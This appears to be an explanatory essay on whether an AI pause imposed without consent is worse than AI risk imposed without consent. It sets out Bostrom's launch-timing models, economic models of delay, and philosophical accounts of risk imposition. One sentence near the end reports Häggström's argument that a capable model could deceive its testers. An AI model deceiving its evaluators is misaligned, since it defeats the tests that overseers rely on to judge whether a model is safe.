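# Whether imposing an AI pause without consent is more objectionable than imposing AI risk without consent

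## The two impositions being compared

Developers impose AI risk when they expose people to a chance of catastrophe from artificial intelligence without those people's authorisation. An AI pause is a halt or slowdown in the development of the most capable AI systems. Its supporters mean to lift it later, whereas a ban has no planned end. Most public argument about the two concerns how likely the catastrophe is and how good the benefits would be. A narrower question is whether one is harder to justify to the people who bear it, since developers and pause advocates would each do something large to billions of people without asking them.

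Both impositions concern superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it.

### Who acts and who bears the cost

AI companies decide what to train and when to release it. Any danger falls on everybody, including people who have never used a chatbot and own no shares in those companies. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) observed in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked very few, or perhaps none, of the world's eight billion people for permission to risk their lives.

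This complaint is unusual because some of the highest risk estimates come from people building AI. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and wrote that AI's builders earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10% and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). On 17 September 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", as quoted by Windows Central, though that describes a broader range of outcomes than extinction.

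In the wider field, the median estimate is lower and opinions vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so no single figure can represent what experts would tell a person being asked for consent.

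Some people reject the risk estimates altogether. The Axios report mentions critics who suspect the companies of talking up their products to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that protects incumbents. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible, because most of them depend on an AI that keeps improving itself without human help, which nobody has demonstrated. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects instead that building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds, because the size of the risk depends on how developers build and how societies govern them. If so, part of the imposition is avoidable, and a person might accept the risk that remains after careful work but strongly object to the risk that comes from haste.

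Governments would impose the pause, at the urging of people who want AI development stopped or slowed. By September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. A measure like this would affect two groups of people quite differently.

Under a pause, developers and their staff would receive an order backed by penalties. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, says this makes state intervention different in character from voluntary restraint, because it can coerce people who are sceptical of the risks and might be right. A pause would also affect a far larger group, the people who would have benefited from AI, though nobody would order them to do anything. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and the philosopher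 Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, hopes for therapies that reverse ageing, in a world where about 170,000 people die every day. For someone whose illness such a system would have cured in time, delay means death, and advocates of a pause have not asked for that person's consent any more than Altman has.

The people exposed to AI risk and the people a pause would affect are almost the same. A 75-year-old man with early Alzheimer's disease, for example, is exposed to the risk of an AI catastrophe, and a pause could deprive him of a cure. The comparison is therefore mostly between two things that others may do to the same person, rather than between two groups of victims.

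### Worse results, wronging, and the burden of justification

Most of the confusion in this debate comes from switching between three claims about an imposition. The first is that it has worse expected results, meaning that the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, add up to a lower total. The second is that it wrongs people, meaning that someone has a legitimate grievance about how others have treated them, whatever the total. The third is that it needs a heavier justification, meaning that there is a presumption against it which only strong reasons can defeat. "More objectionable" refers to wronging and the burden of justification, not to expected results alone.

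Everyday cases show that the three are distinct. A doctor who gives a blood transfusion to a competent adult who has refused it wrongs the patient, even though the transfusion may well save the patient's life. A town council that chooses the poorer of two bridge designs after a fair vote produces worse expected results but wrongs nobody. Firefighters need a reason to break down a stranger's door, whereas a passer-by needs none to walk past it. If the house is on fire, the firefighters have a reason, and the owner has no grievance against them.

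The same gaps appear in the AI case. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, then calculates its effect on expected lifespan. A reader could accept every figure and still say that a surgeon needs the patient's consent. Haggstrom makes roughly this reply in *Full speed ahead!*, complaining that Bostrom writes nothing about consent and calling the omission "shockingly elitist". But the objection also applies to pause advocates. A pause could have the best expected results of any policy and still wrong someone who dies waiting for a treatment it delayed.

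Imposing a risk on people without their consent is not always objectionable. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that driving to work raises other people's chance of dying, as does talking to them with a cold coming on, and nobody asks their permission first. An objection to imposed AI risk therefore has to explain how that risk differs from the risk of driving. The obvious candidates are its probability and scale, so expected results still matter, because they help determine how strong the justification must be.

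### Individual and collective consent

Consent changes what one person may do to another. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) describes consent as an act by which one person empowers another, for example by giving up any moral objection to what the other is about to do. On this account, consent counts only if the person can reason about the matter, holds true beliefs that include the relevant facts, and is neither under the other party's power nor misled by them.

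Individual consent here means agreement by each affected person, any of whom could refuse. Collective consent means authorisation by a group through a fair procedure such as a vote, and it binds the members who disagree.

Developers do not have everyone's consent to impose the risk, since many people are plainly unwilling. A pause would not have everyone's consent either, since researchers who think the danger is imaginary and patients who would rather accept the risk could refuse. Häggström (2025) recognizes that this standard is unworkable for anything that affects the whole of society, because giving every person a veto would in effect prohibit large projects and stop technological progress. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that anything weaker should not be called informed consent because it gives individuals no right to opt out.

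Giving everyone a veto also cannot settle the dispute, because a veto protects whichever course counts as the default, and the default is itself disputed. Nobody could build superintelligence if everyone had a veto over building it, but nobody could stop the developers if the veto applied to stopping them instead.

Häggström responds by dropping the requirement of individual consent and insisting on collective consent. In the 2025 paper, he calls for elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand the subject, and he notes that neither condition was met at the time. In the later reply to Bostrom, he says a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

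It is less clear whether either side has collective consent than whether it has individual consent. Developers can say that they work in democracies whose legislatures could have stopped them and chose not to. This is weak permission, and it fails Häggström's test because voters have not been seriously asked. A legislature that enacted a pause would have a stronger claim to authority over its own citizens, including those who disagreed, but not over people in other countries. A patient in Lagos who loses a treatment because of a law passed in Washington had no vote on that law, just as she had no vote on the release of the model. The condition about relevant facts would also be hard to meet in a vote on either proposal, because the researchers in the 2023 survey gave estimates ranging from 0% to 100%.

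### Short pauses, long pauses and bans

"Pause" covers very different measures, from a delay of a few months to a global ban. Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes a mild version, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A long worldwide halt would be far more restrictive, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that it would have to bind all relevant companies and governments. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go furthest, calling for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom notes that their treaty would have unlimited duration, but that they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

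The longer any of these pauses lasts, the stronger the objection to it. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives a crude upper limit of about 15 million deaths for a 90-day pause and about 620 million for a ten-year one. The actual toll is lower, perhaps much lower, because it includes only deaths that advanced AI would have prevented, and only to the extent that the pause delays the cures. The people who die because of the pause, whom nobody can identify now, are those who die between the day the cures would have arrived and the day they do arrive. That interval may fall years after the pause has ended.

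How much a pause imposes on someone also depends on their age. A healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing from a 90-day pause. A pause differs from a ban in that it is meant to be lifted, but that intention is worth little to people who will die before then. Bostrom puts the average remaining life of people now alive at about 40 years, so a 40-year halt would effectively be a ban for about half the people alive when it began.

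However, a longer pause also gives researchers more time to make AI safe. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this in a personal capacity, observes that in some realistic scenarios humanity dies for lack of that time. Bostrom's own models often favour a brief pause just before full deployment. A longer one therefore needs a stronger justification, which it may have if researchers use the time well. It also has drawbacks besides delayed medicine. Carlsmith worries most about the concentration of power that an international halt would tend to bring, and about losing ground to authoritarian governments.

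Carlsmith also distinguishes restraint that one company undertakes alone from restraint that several accept together or that a government enforces. A company ahead of its rivals can spend its lead on safety work without coercing anyone, but the patients still have to wait. Their objection to the delay is therefore separate from the developers' objection to coercion, and a policy can avoid one without avoiding the other.

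### Where the comparison turns

Much of the comparison depends on how many people each imposition would harm, how likely the harm is, and how severe it would be. Both are uncertain, because estimates of the risk of catastrophe vary widely and the cures that a pause might delay do not yet exist.

Many people think it is worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent one, so agreeing on the size of the harms would not settle which imposition is more objectionable. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm. A company whose system kills people seems clearly to be doing harm. A government that stops a company from developing a cure is harder to classify, because the disease kills the patient but the government has blocked the help.

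The comparison also depends on the baseline, the situation against which a person counts as harmed or benefited. Compared with the world as it is today, a pause takes nothing away from anyone, while the developers add a danger. But if the baseline is the world that continued development would produce, a pause takes away something people would have received. Bostrom denies that either path is a safe starting point, given what already kills people every day.

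The two impositions also distribute their harms differently. In moral philosophy, a person's complaint against an action is their reason to object to it because of what it does to them. Extinction would give everyone alive a complaint. A pause would give the strongest complaints to the old and the ill, and much weaker ones to most of the young. Judging the impositions by their effect on the worst-affected person may therefore rank them differently from adding up their effects on everyone.

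The last consideration is who has the authority to decide. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Karpf (2026) responded in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* by asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Someone can agree with a decision and still deny that the person who made it had any authority to do so. Carlsmith considers the state the natural body to act within a country, because private firms in a race will not coordinate by default. No equivalent body exists for the whole world, and Carlsmith is not at all sure that creating one would be desirable, even if it made AI much safer.

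## Formal models: what each imposition could cost people now alive

Death from AI and death while waiting for AI both take years of life from people, so one calculation can compare them. Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance, counting only the interests of people who already exist, and looks for the launch date (when superintelligence is deployed at scale) that would give them the most expected life. In the discussion under the forum version of his paper, he wrote that he would not endorse this stance all things considered, but thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view.

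### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom offers his surgery analogy in place of a common comparison with Russian roulette, in which anyone who refuses to play stays safe. His patient has advanced coronary artery disease and is considering a bypass. Without it, the patient may live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of death. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk, but the patient gains many healthy years if it succeeds. The right time to operate depends on the patient's attitude to risk, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

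The simplest version of the model has two options, launching now or never. If nobody ever launches, the average person has Bostrom's 40 remaining years. After a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If the probability of failure is x, launching gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 whenever x is below about 97%.

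The general rule also allows for the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before launch and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

The 97% limit depends heavily on the assumption that success would give people 1,400 more years of life. If it gave them only 60 years, instead of the 40 they would have otherwise, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. When a reader objected to the 1,400 figure, Bostrom replied that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

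Two other assumptions matter as much. The first is that everybody gets the medicine. If only a tenth of people received it and the rest kept their 40 years, the same arithmetic would put the limit at 77%. If only one person in a hundred received it, the limit would be 25%. In both cases, those left out would bear the risk without benefiting. The second is that failure means death and nothing worse. Some readers of the forum version feared permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. If a failed launch gave people 1,400 years as bad as the good years would have been good, the limit would be 49%.

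### Waiting for safer AI

Launching now and never launching are not the only options, since researchers can use a delay to make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, safety work reduces the risk of failure by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying at the ordinary rate. The best moment to launch comes when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where r is the rate of safety progress, expressed as a continuous rate.

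If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is about 19%. At that point, another year of work would cut the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points, but in the model each person also has about a 2% chance of dying that year and so missing a launch that would have succeeded. These effects cancel, and waiting longer shortens expected life.

The length of the wait depends on how far the risk has to fall. Starting from 20%, it reaches the threshold in eight months, and starting from 50% it takes a little over nine years. Faster safety work lowers the threshold. If researchers could halve the risk every year, the best policy would be to wait until it reached about 3%, which would take 2.6 years from 20%. If they could reduce it by only 1% a year, the best policy would be to launch immediately even at a 50% risk, because waiting would reduce the risk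 so little.

These waits are short compared with the pauses many campaigners want. After the wait, someone who accepts the model and its numbers would still expose everyone alive to roughly a one-in-five chance of death, because the average person would gain from it.

### The most a year's delay could cost

A simpler check starts from the world's 170,000 deaths a day. At that rate, a one-year delay could lead to at most about 62 million deaths, or 0.75% of humanity. Extinction would kill everyone, so the delay saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

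If a safety programme removes a tenth of the risk in its first year, it lowers a 20% risk by two percentage points and passes this test easily, but it lowers a 5% risk by only half a point and might fail.

Bostrom's timing model turns 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. Applied to the whole world, that rate would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Real death rates are low for most people now alive and climb steeply with age. The simplification barely affects the choice between now and never, which depends on total remaining life, but it greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

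Putting the real rate of 0.75% into the same formula lowers the launch threshold from 19% to 6%. If the starting risk is 20%, the best wait then rises from eight months to about eleven years. The exact answer would be slightly shorter, because the people now alive will age during the wait and die at a higher rate. Even so, a reader who accepts every other assumption could reasonably favour a pause of about a decade.

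### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three features of how people value their futures, starting with impatience. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life is worth half as much if it comes about 23 years later, so the later centuries of a 1,400-year life count for almost nothing. This lowers the limit for launching now rather than never from 97% to 44%.

A better life after launch, by contrast, favors launching sooner, because each year of waiting is spent in worse conditions. This effect levels off once the future is attractive enough. Making it a thousand times better then changes little, and the chance of reaching it matters most.

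The last feature is diminishing returns to extra years. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom uses a standard utility function with a curvature of 0.26, a typical value from health economics, which makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years instead of 35 times. This is mild caution, because before any discounting, a person with that curvature would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of doubling their remaining years.

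The table shows how long it is best to wait, according to Bostrom, when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
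| With life twice as good after launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With risk aversion | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

In the last row, the risk remaining at launch is about 18% for a starting risk of 20%, and 21% for the two higher starting risks. Adding caution therefore lengthens the wait without bringing the final risk near zero. All four rows use the exaggerated death rate of 2.5%.

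### A pause just before launch

The models so far assume that safety progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks the rate would jump once a system capable of superintelligence existed, because researchers could study that system and use its abilities in their work. He therefore divides the future into the period before such a system exists and a deliberate pause afterwards.

In one of his scenarios, capability is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, at 25% for the next year, and then slowly. If the initial risk is 20%, the best pause after capability is a little over nine months, which leaves a risk of about 9%. If the initial risk is 80%, the best pause is 2.2 years.

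If someone could also speed up the first period, the best plan in the 20% case would be to reach capability immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The model gives some support to a later pause, but not to halting development now.

Choosing the launch date in response to test results can work better than fixing it in advance. In another version of the model, nobody knows the initial risk, and each test gives the developers some evidence about it. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Bostrom observes that testing helps only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

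All these models treat the launch date as something that can be set directly. In practice, a government would have to design and enforce the pause, and Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could go wrong. In several of them, the dangerous work continues. It may move to less cooperative states, go underground, or shift to military programmes if the rules exempt national security. Regulators may produce paperwork without reducing the real risks.

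A pause could also come too early, and people might then conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI capabilities may jump suddenly when it ends. Meanwhile, the world would remain exposed to the dangers of existing AI, and perhaps to a recession. Campaigning for a pause could also provoke extremism or a backlash from industry.

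The remaining dangers come from the power needed to enforce a halt. A strong control apparatus could push the world towards totalitarianism, accusations of cheating could start a conflict between states, and a temporary halt could become permanent. Bostrom suggests that a halt might become permanent if the people with influence are always fairly young and healthy, because each new group will have its own reasons to wait.

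One reader of the forum version replied that most of these dangers are ways of failing to pause, and that states are already racing. This reasonably answers the worry about work moving elsewhere, but not the worries about control and permanence, which grow as enforcement becomes more effective. Bostrom therefore prefers that a leading company voluntarily use up its lead by pausing, since that pause would end when a competitor caught up. He also admits that the leaders are at most a few months ahead. None of the fourteen dangers is quantified, so they can't be added to the calculations above.

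### Who gains most from speed

The best launch date differs from person to person. The old and the sick gain most from speed because they are the least likely to survive a delay. If safety improves by 10% a year, the threshold formula implies that someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying each year should want a launch as soon as the risk falls to 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everyone, so on length of life alone, they gain nothing from launching this year instead of next.

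Poor people also gain from speed, because they have less to lose and more to gain. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the 40 that remain, a person whose quality of life stayed the same should accept a risk of up to 33%, but a person whose life became ten times better should accept up to 93%. Poor people also tend to die sooner, and even though poor countries have younger populations, the average person there has fewer years left than the average person in a rich country. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore launch earlier than one that counts everyone equally.

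Bostrom disputes the objection that extra years matter less to a person of 80 because they have already had a full life. He argues that people confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which the new medicine is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, so they valued staying alive even in poor condition.

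The argument from poverty is weaker than the argument from age because it assumes that the cures would reach poor people soon after launch. Bostrom sets aside the question of who would get them. A poor person who could never afford the treatment has no medical reason to want an early launch.

### Counting income and services instead of years

Economists have built similar models around consumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) imagines a planner who runs a growth-boosting AI with a constant yearly risk of extinction and must decide when to switch it off. Bostrom reports that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more.

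The reason is easiest to see with two common assumptions about income. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, growth may remain worth a risk for a long time. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, which is a more cautious assumption, the gains soon run out, while each year of operation still carries a risk of extinction. Jones finds that the planner should tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces mortality, because extra years of life do not lose their value as quickly as extra income does. The case for accepting a risk of extinction therefore depends mainly on medicine, and it is much weaker for a company whose AI would only make people richer.

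Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures the downside of caution by the services an AI company's customers lose. The company divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger models and doing safety research. A regulator promises a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe in any month and a deadline for each stage of development. "Catastrophe" here means an irreversible loss of human control, which need not kill everyone.

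The numbers are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI goes from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. The regulator allows up to 12 more months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. By the end the danger would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 of the 30 months available.

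Gan proposes doing the safety research first and then following the normal path of development. This is feasible because computing power doubles every six months, so a company that starts a year late can repeat the path with an eighth of its capacity instead of the half it would originally have needed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, including everything from the first two years. If safety research is as productive as the forecasters' judgments imply, a 7.5-month head start for safety is enough and customers lose only about 4%.

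A one-year delay could lead to the deaths of at most 0.75% of humanity, and it would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 67 percentage points. Even if only one loss of control in fifty ended in extinction, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused. But this result holds only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how much such research reduces the danger. If it is much less productive, no policy can keep both promises.

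Gan also identifies a danger that counts against Bostrom's plan to hurry to capability and pause there. Training a stronger model is risky, but so is operating a powerful one, and a pause stops only the training. In his main calculations, Bostrom places the AI risk at launch, so keeping a capable system unreleased counts as safe. He also tests a case in which ordinary death rates double at that stage because the world has become more dangerous. In the five-year scenario with an initial risk of 20%, this shortens the best pause from nine months to less than four. That is a reason to keep the late pause short, and it may also be a reason to slow down before anyone has such a system.

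### The 97% who die for the 3%

One of the sharpest objections is to a footnote in Bostrom's paper, where he writes that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to a certainty that 97% of people die while the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy rises from 40 to 42 years in both cases, but in the second about eight billion people are certain to die.

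The reader who raised this on the forum also argued that anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should prefer the second deal to the first, because it leaves survivors who could rebuild. Since almost everybody would call the second deal horrible, they should reject the first as well. The problem remains with less extreme numbers. At the 19% threshold, the equivalent deal kills about 1.5 billion people so that the others can live much longer.

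Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable, only shown that life expectancy would still rise at risks up to that level. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the statistics match. He also noted that egalitarians may object to a lottery's very unequal outcomes in themselves, even though everyone has an equal chance.

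The last answer weakens the objection. The second deal is repugnant partly because some people profit from the deaths of others, which doesn't happen in a gamble that everyone wins or loses together. The second answer is less convincing, because many critics deny that a company that builds a dangerous system is merely letting technology advance. To give the first answer is to concede the main point, that a rise in average life expectancy does not make a risk acceptable.

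### Other routes to a longer life

In the models, superintelligence is people's main hope of living past the usual age of death. If medicine could lower death rates without it, people would lose less by waiting. In the simplest timing model, if ordinary medicine brought everyone's death rate down to 0.07%, the prospect of a longer life would be no reason to accept any AI risk that further work could remove.

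Bostrom tests this case in the fuller model, where impatience and the hope of a better life are still reasons to launch at some point. In the five-year scenario with an initial risk of 80%, the best pause lengthens from 2.2 to 7.4 years, or to 22 years if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. He also says confidence in a coming breakthrough against ageing might justify a delay of 50 years.

As another reader complained, Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he treats the pace of safety research in great detail. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to place any pause as late as possible. That is plausible, but the main tables still leave out the breakthrough, so they favour early launch more than a full calculation would.

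### Children, and people not yet born

People care about more than their own lifespans. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch might prefer a later one for the sake of her grandchildren. Bostrom accepts this and points out that young people also love their parents and grandparents, who need the cures sooner. He thinks the two effects may roughly cancel out.

Nothing similar offsets the wish that humanity should continue. People who already exist have this wish, so a model that counts only their interests could include it. One reader reran the timing model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% initial risk and safety improving by 10% a year, this modest concern for posterity raised the best wait from eight months to 11 years, overturning the advice to hurry. Expected life fell from 1,120 years to 1,008,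 and the risk at launch would be about 6%.

Counting future people directly would strengthen the case for delay even more. Extinction would prevent every later generation, whereas a delay of a few decades would take only a small part of a very long future. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work shows that even very long delays can be best on this view if they reduce the risk of extinction. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, still found that deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole at risks of a few percent. Binder adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. If so, a company's leaders could take a gamble that is good for them and bad for humanity, even though they would die with everyone else if it failed.

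Some readers objected to leaving out future people. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a faint hope of immortality. Under the go/no-go rule, a medieval population with 40 years left to live should have risked extinction for a 3% chance of an elixir that gave them 1,400 years. Bostrom defended the exercise as a study of one moral view among several, and argued that governments in practice care far more about living citizens than about distant generations. He may well be right about how governments behave, but that does not show that they are right to neglect people who are not yet born.

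### Who may decide

One critic complained that in Bostrom's surgery analogy, the patient's wishes don't count and a utilitarian planner chooses the timing. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the options can inform that decision regardless of who ought to make it. He expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

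This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculations, but it doesn't answer Häggström's objection about consent. A launch would impose the risk on eight billion people at once, and the models imply that those people should want different launch dates. A gravely ill man may want a launch at a risk of 48%, while his healthy granddaughter would gain by waiting until the risk was close to zero. Averaging their life expectancies doesn't give a company or a government the authority to choose for them.

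## Moral argument: exposing people to a risk they did not accept

Häggström begins his case against AI developers with an example of a passenger sharing a taxi with two close relatives. A drawbridge ahead begins to lift for a ship, and the driver, annoyed by the delay, asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes that any sane passenger would refuse. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death means an expected loss of 146 days, far more than the five minutes saved.

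Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding in August 2025 whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5. He finds three differences and thinks each makes Altman's duty of restraint heavier. The passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. The AI case puts eight billion lives at risk instead of four. The driver also asks for permission, whereas Altman asked almost nobody for it.

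Two of these differences are less clear-cut than Häggström suggests. An unknown probability may turn out to be much lower than 1%, so ignorance counts against a release only if developers owe people evidence of safety. The possible benefits also grow with the number of lives at stake. If superintelligence offered people another 1,360 years, as Bostrom's model assumes, a closer comparison would be a taxi taking a man with a heart attack to a hospital across the bridge. His family might well tell the driver to jump, but the driver would still have to ask them, because they are awake and can answer. The argument therefore depends mostly on the lack of permission.

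OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no catastrophe followed. The release may still have wronged people, just as passengers have good reason to be furious with a driver who jumps the bridge without asking them, even if they land safely.

### Whether a harmless risk can wrong someone

It is harder to explain what the passengers have lost. Suppose they slept through the jump and never heard about it. They were not hurt or frightened, and they arrived five minutes early.

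The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), objected to imposing risk partly because of the fear it causes. He imagined a society that permits assault as long as the attacker compensates the victim. Everyone there would live in fear, including people who were never attacked, and no attacker would owe those people compensation. This applies to AI to some extent, since people who build it have publicly said that it could kill everyone. But fear cannot explain why the jump was wrong if the passengers slept through it.

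The legal philosopher John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), attributes the wrong to a loss of autonomy. People need a range of acceptable options to direct their own lives, and imposing a risk removes safe ones. A hidden trap on one of several paths removes a safe option even for a walker who takes another path. The sleeping passengers lost the option of waiting safely at the bridge. Someone who wants nothing to do with AI has lost more, because neither moving abroad nor refusing to use chatbots protects them from an extinction risk.

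Critics can reply that this is an odd description of the injury, since people mind a risk of death because they might die. The account also seems to explain little of the injury to a person who would have made all the same choices anyway.

Republican political philosophers, who understand freedom as not living at another's mercy, think the wrong lies in the power to impose the risk. On their view, a company that can expose people to danger whenever it likes dominates them if they have no effective way to stop it. This account fits the AI case well. Unlike the other accounts, it implies that the same risk would stop being domination if the people who bear it controlled the decision.

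### Why some risks must be permissible

The philosopher Klaus Steigleder argues in *Risk and Rights* that an unqualified right not to be put at risk of harm would have absurd consequences, because almost everything people do in a modern society creates some risk for others. Driving is the standard example. He does find it plausible at first glance that people have such a right if they have a right not to be harmed.

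Even the risk of a global catastrophe can be too small to matter. Häggström points out that crossing a street could set off a chain of events that ends in disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. He puts the chance of this happening above 10⁻³⁰ and says he would not object to releasing an AI that carried a risk of 10⁻³⁰.

Decker argues that anyone who accepts everyday risks such as driving already agrees that endangering others is sometimes permissible. The question is then how much risk is too much, and Decker thinks answering it means weighing consequences, with no role for rights.

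In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. An equitable system of risk-taking overrides it if the system works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving can meet this condition, because each person endangers others, accepts a similar danger from them and gains from being able to travel. The sizes of the risks and benefits still matter, but a large total benefit does not justify endangering someone who gets nothing from it.

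### Size of the risk

One test of whether a risk can be imposed without consent is whether it is small enough. Societies generally tolerate road crashes, which kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 7,000. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 5%. At current rates, a person would have to be exposed to traffic for about 350 years to face a 5% risk of dying in a crash.

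Even much smaller probabilities are troubling when everyone could die. Häggström calculates that a release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would kill 8,000 people on average. He takes this figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses soon leads to strange results. If the loss includes 10¹⁶ possible future people, the same release would kill ten billion on average. With the largest estimates of the future population, this reasoning would make even crossing the street indefensible.

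Estimates of AI risk are also far too rough for such fine distinctions. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* adds that for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose a company's experts report a risk of one in a million, but one in a thousand such reports is so wrong that the true risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the reported figure.

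Häggström concludes that developers must show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) also places the burden of proof on developers, but for a different reason. It argues that general intelligence may not have been an evolutionary advantage in the long run, so there is little basis for assuming that engineering more of it will be benign. It adds that this does not mean governments should prohibit AGI.

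In practice, the demand may come close to a prohibition. Häggström himself argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a sufficiently capable model could deceive its testers. If so, developers cannot meet the demand until someone develops a better kind of evidence than tests.

### Mutual benefit and reciprocity

The size of a risk cannot be the only test of whether it is acceptable, because patients sensibly accept a 5% risk of death in surgery when the disease is worse. Decker makes a similar claim about AI, that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström expects the average person to respond to such an offer with disbelief, even at a risk of 1%. Both are guessing, and a guess about what people would accept is a weaker justification than their agreement. Even someone who feels sure that people would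 agree can still ask them.

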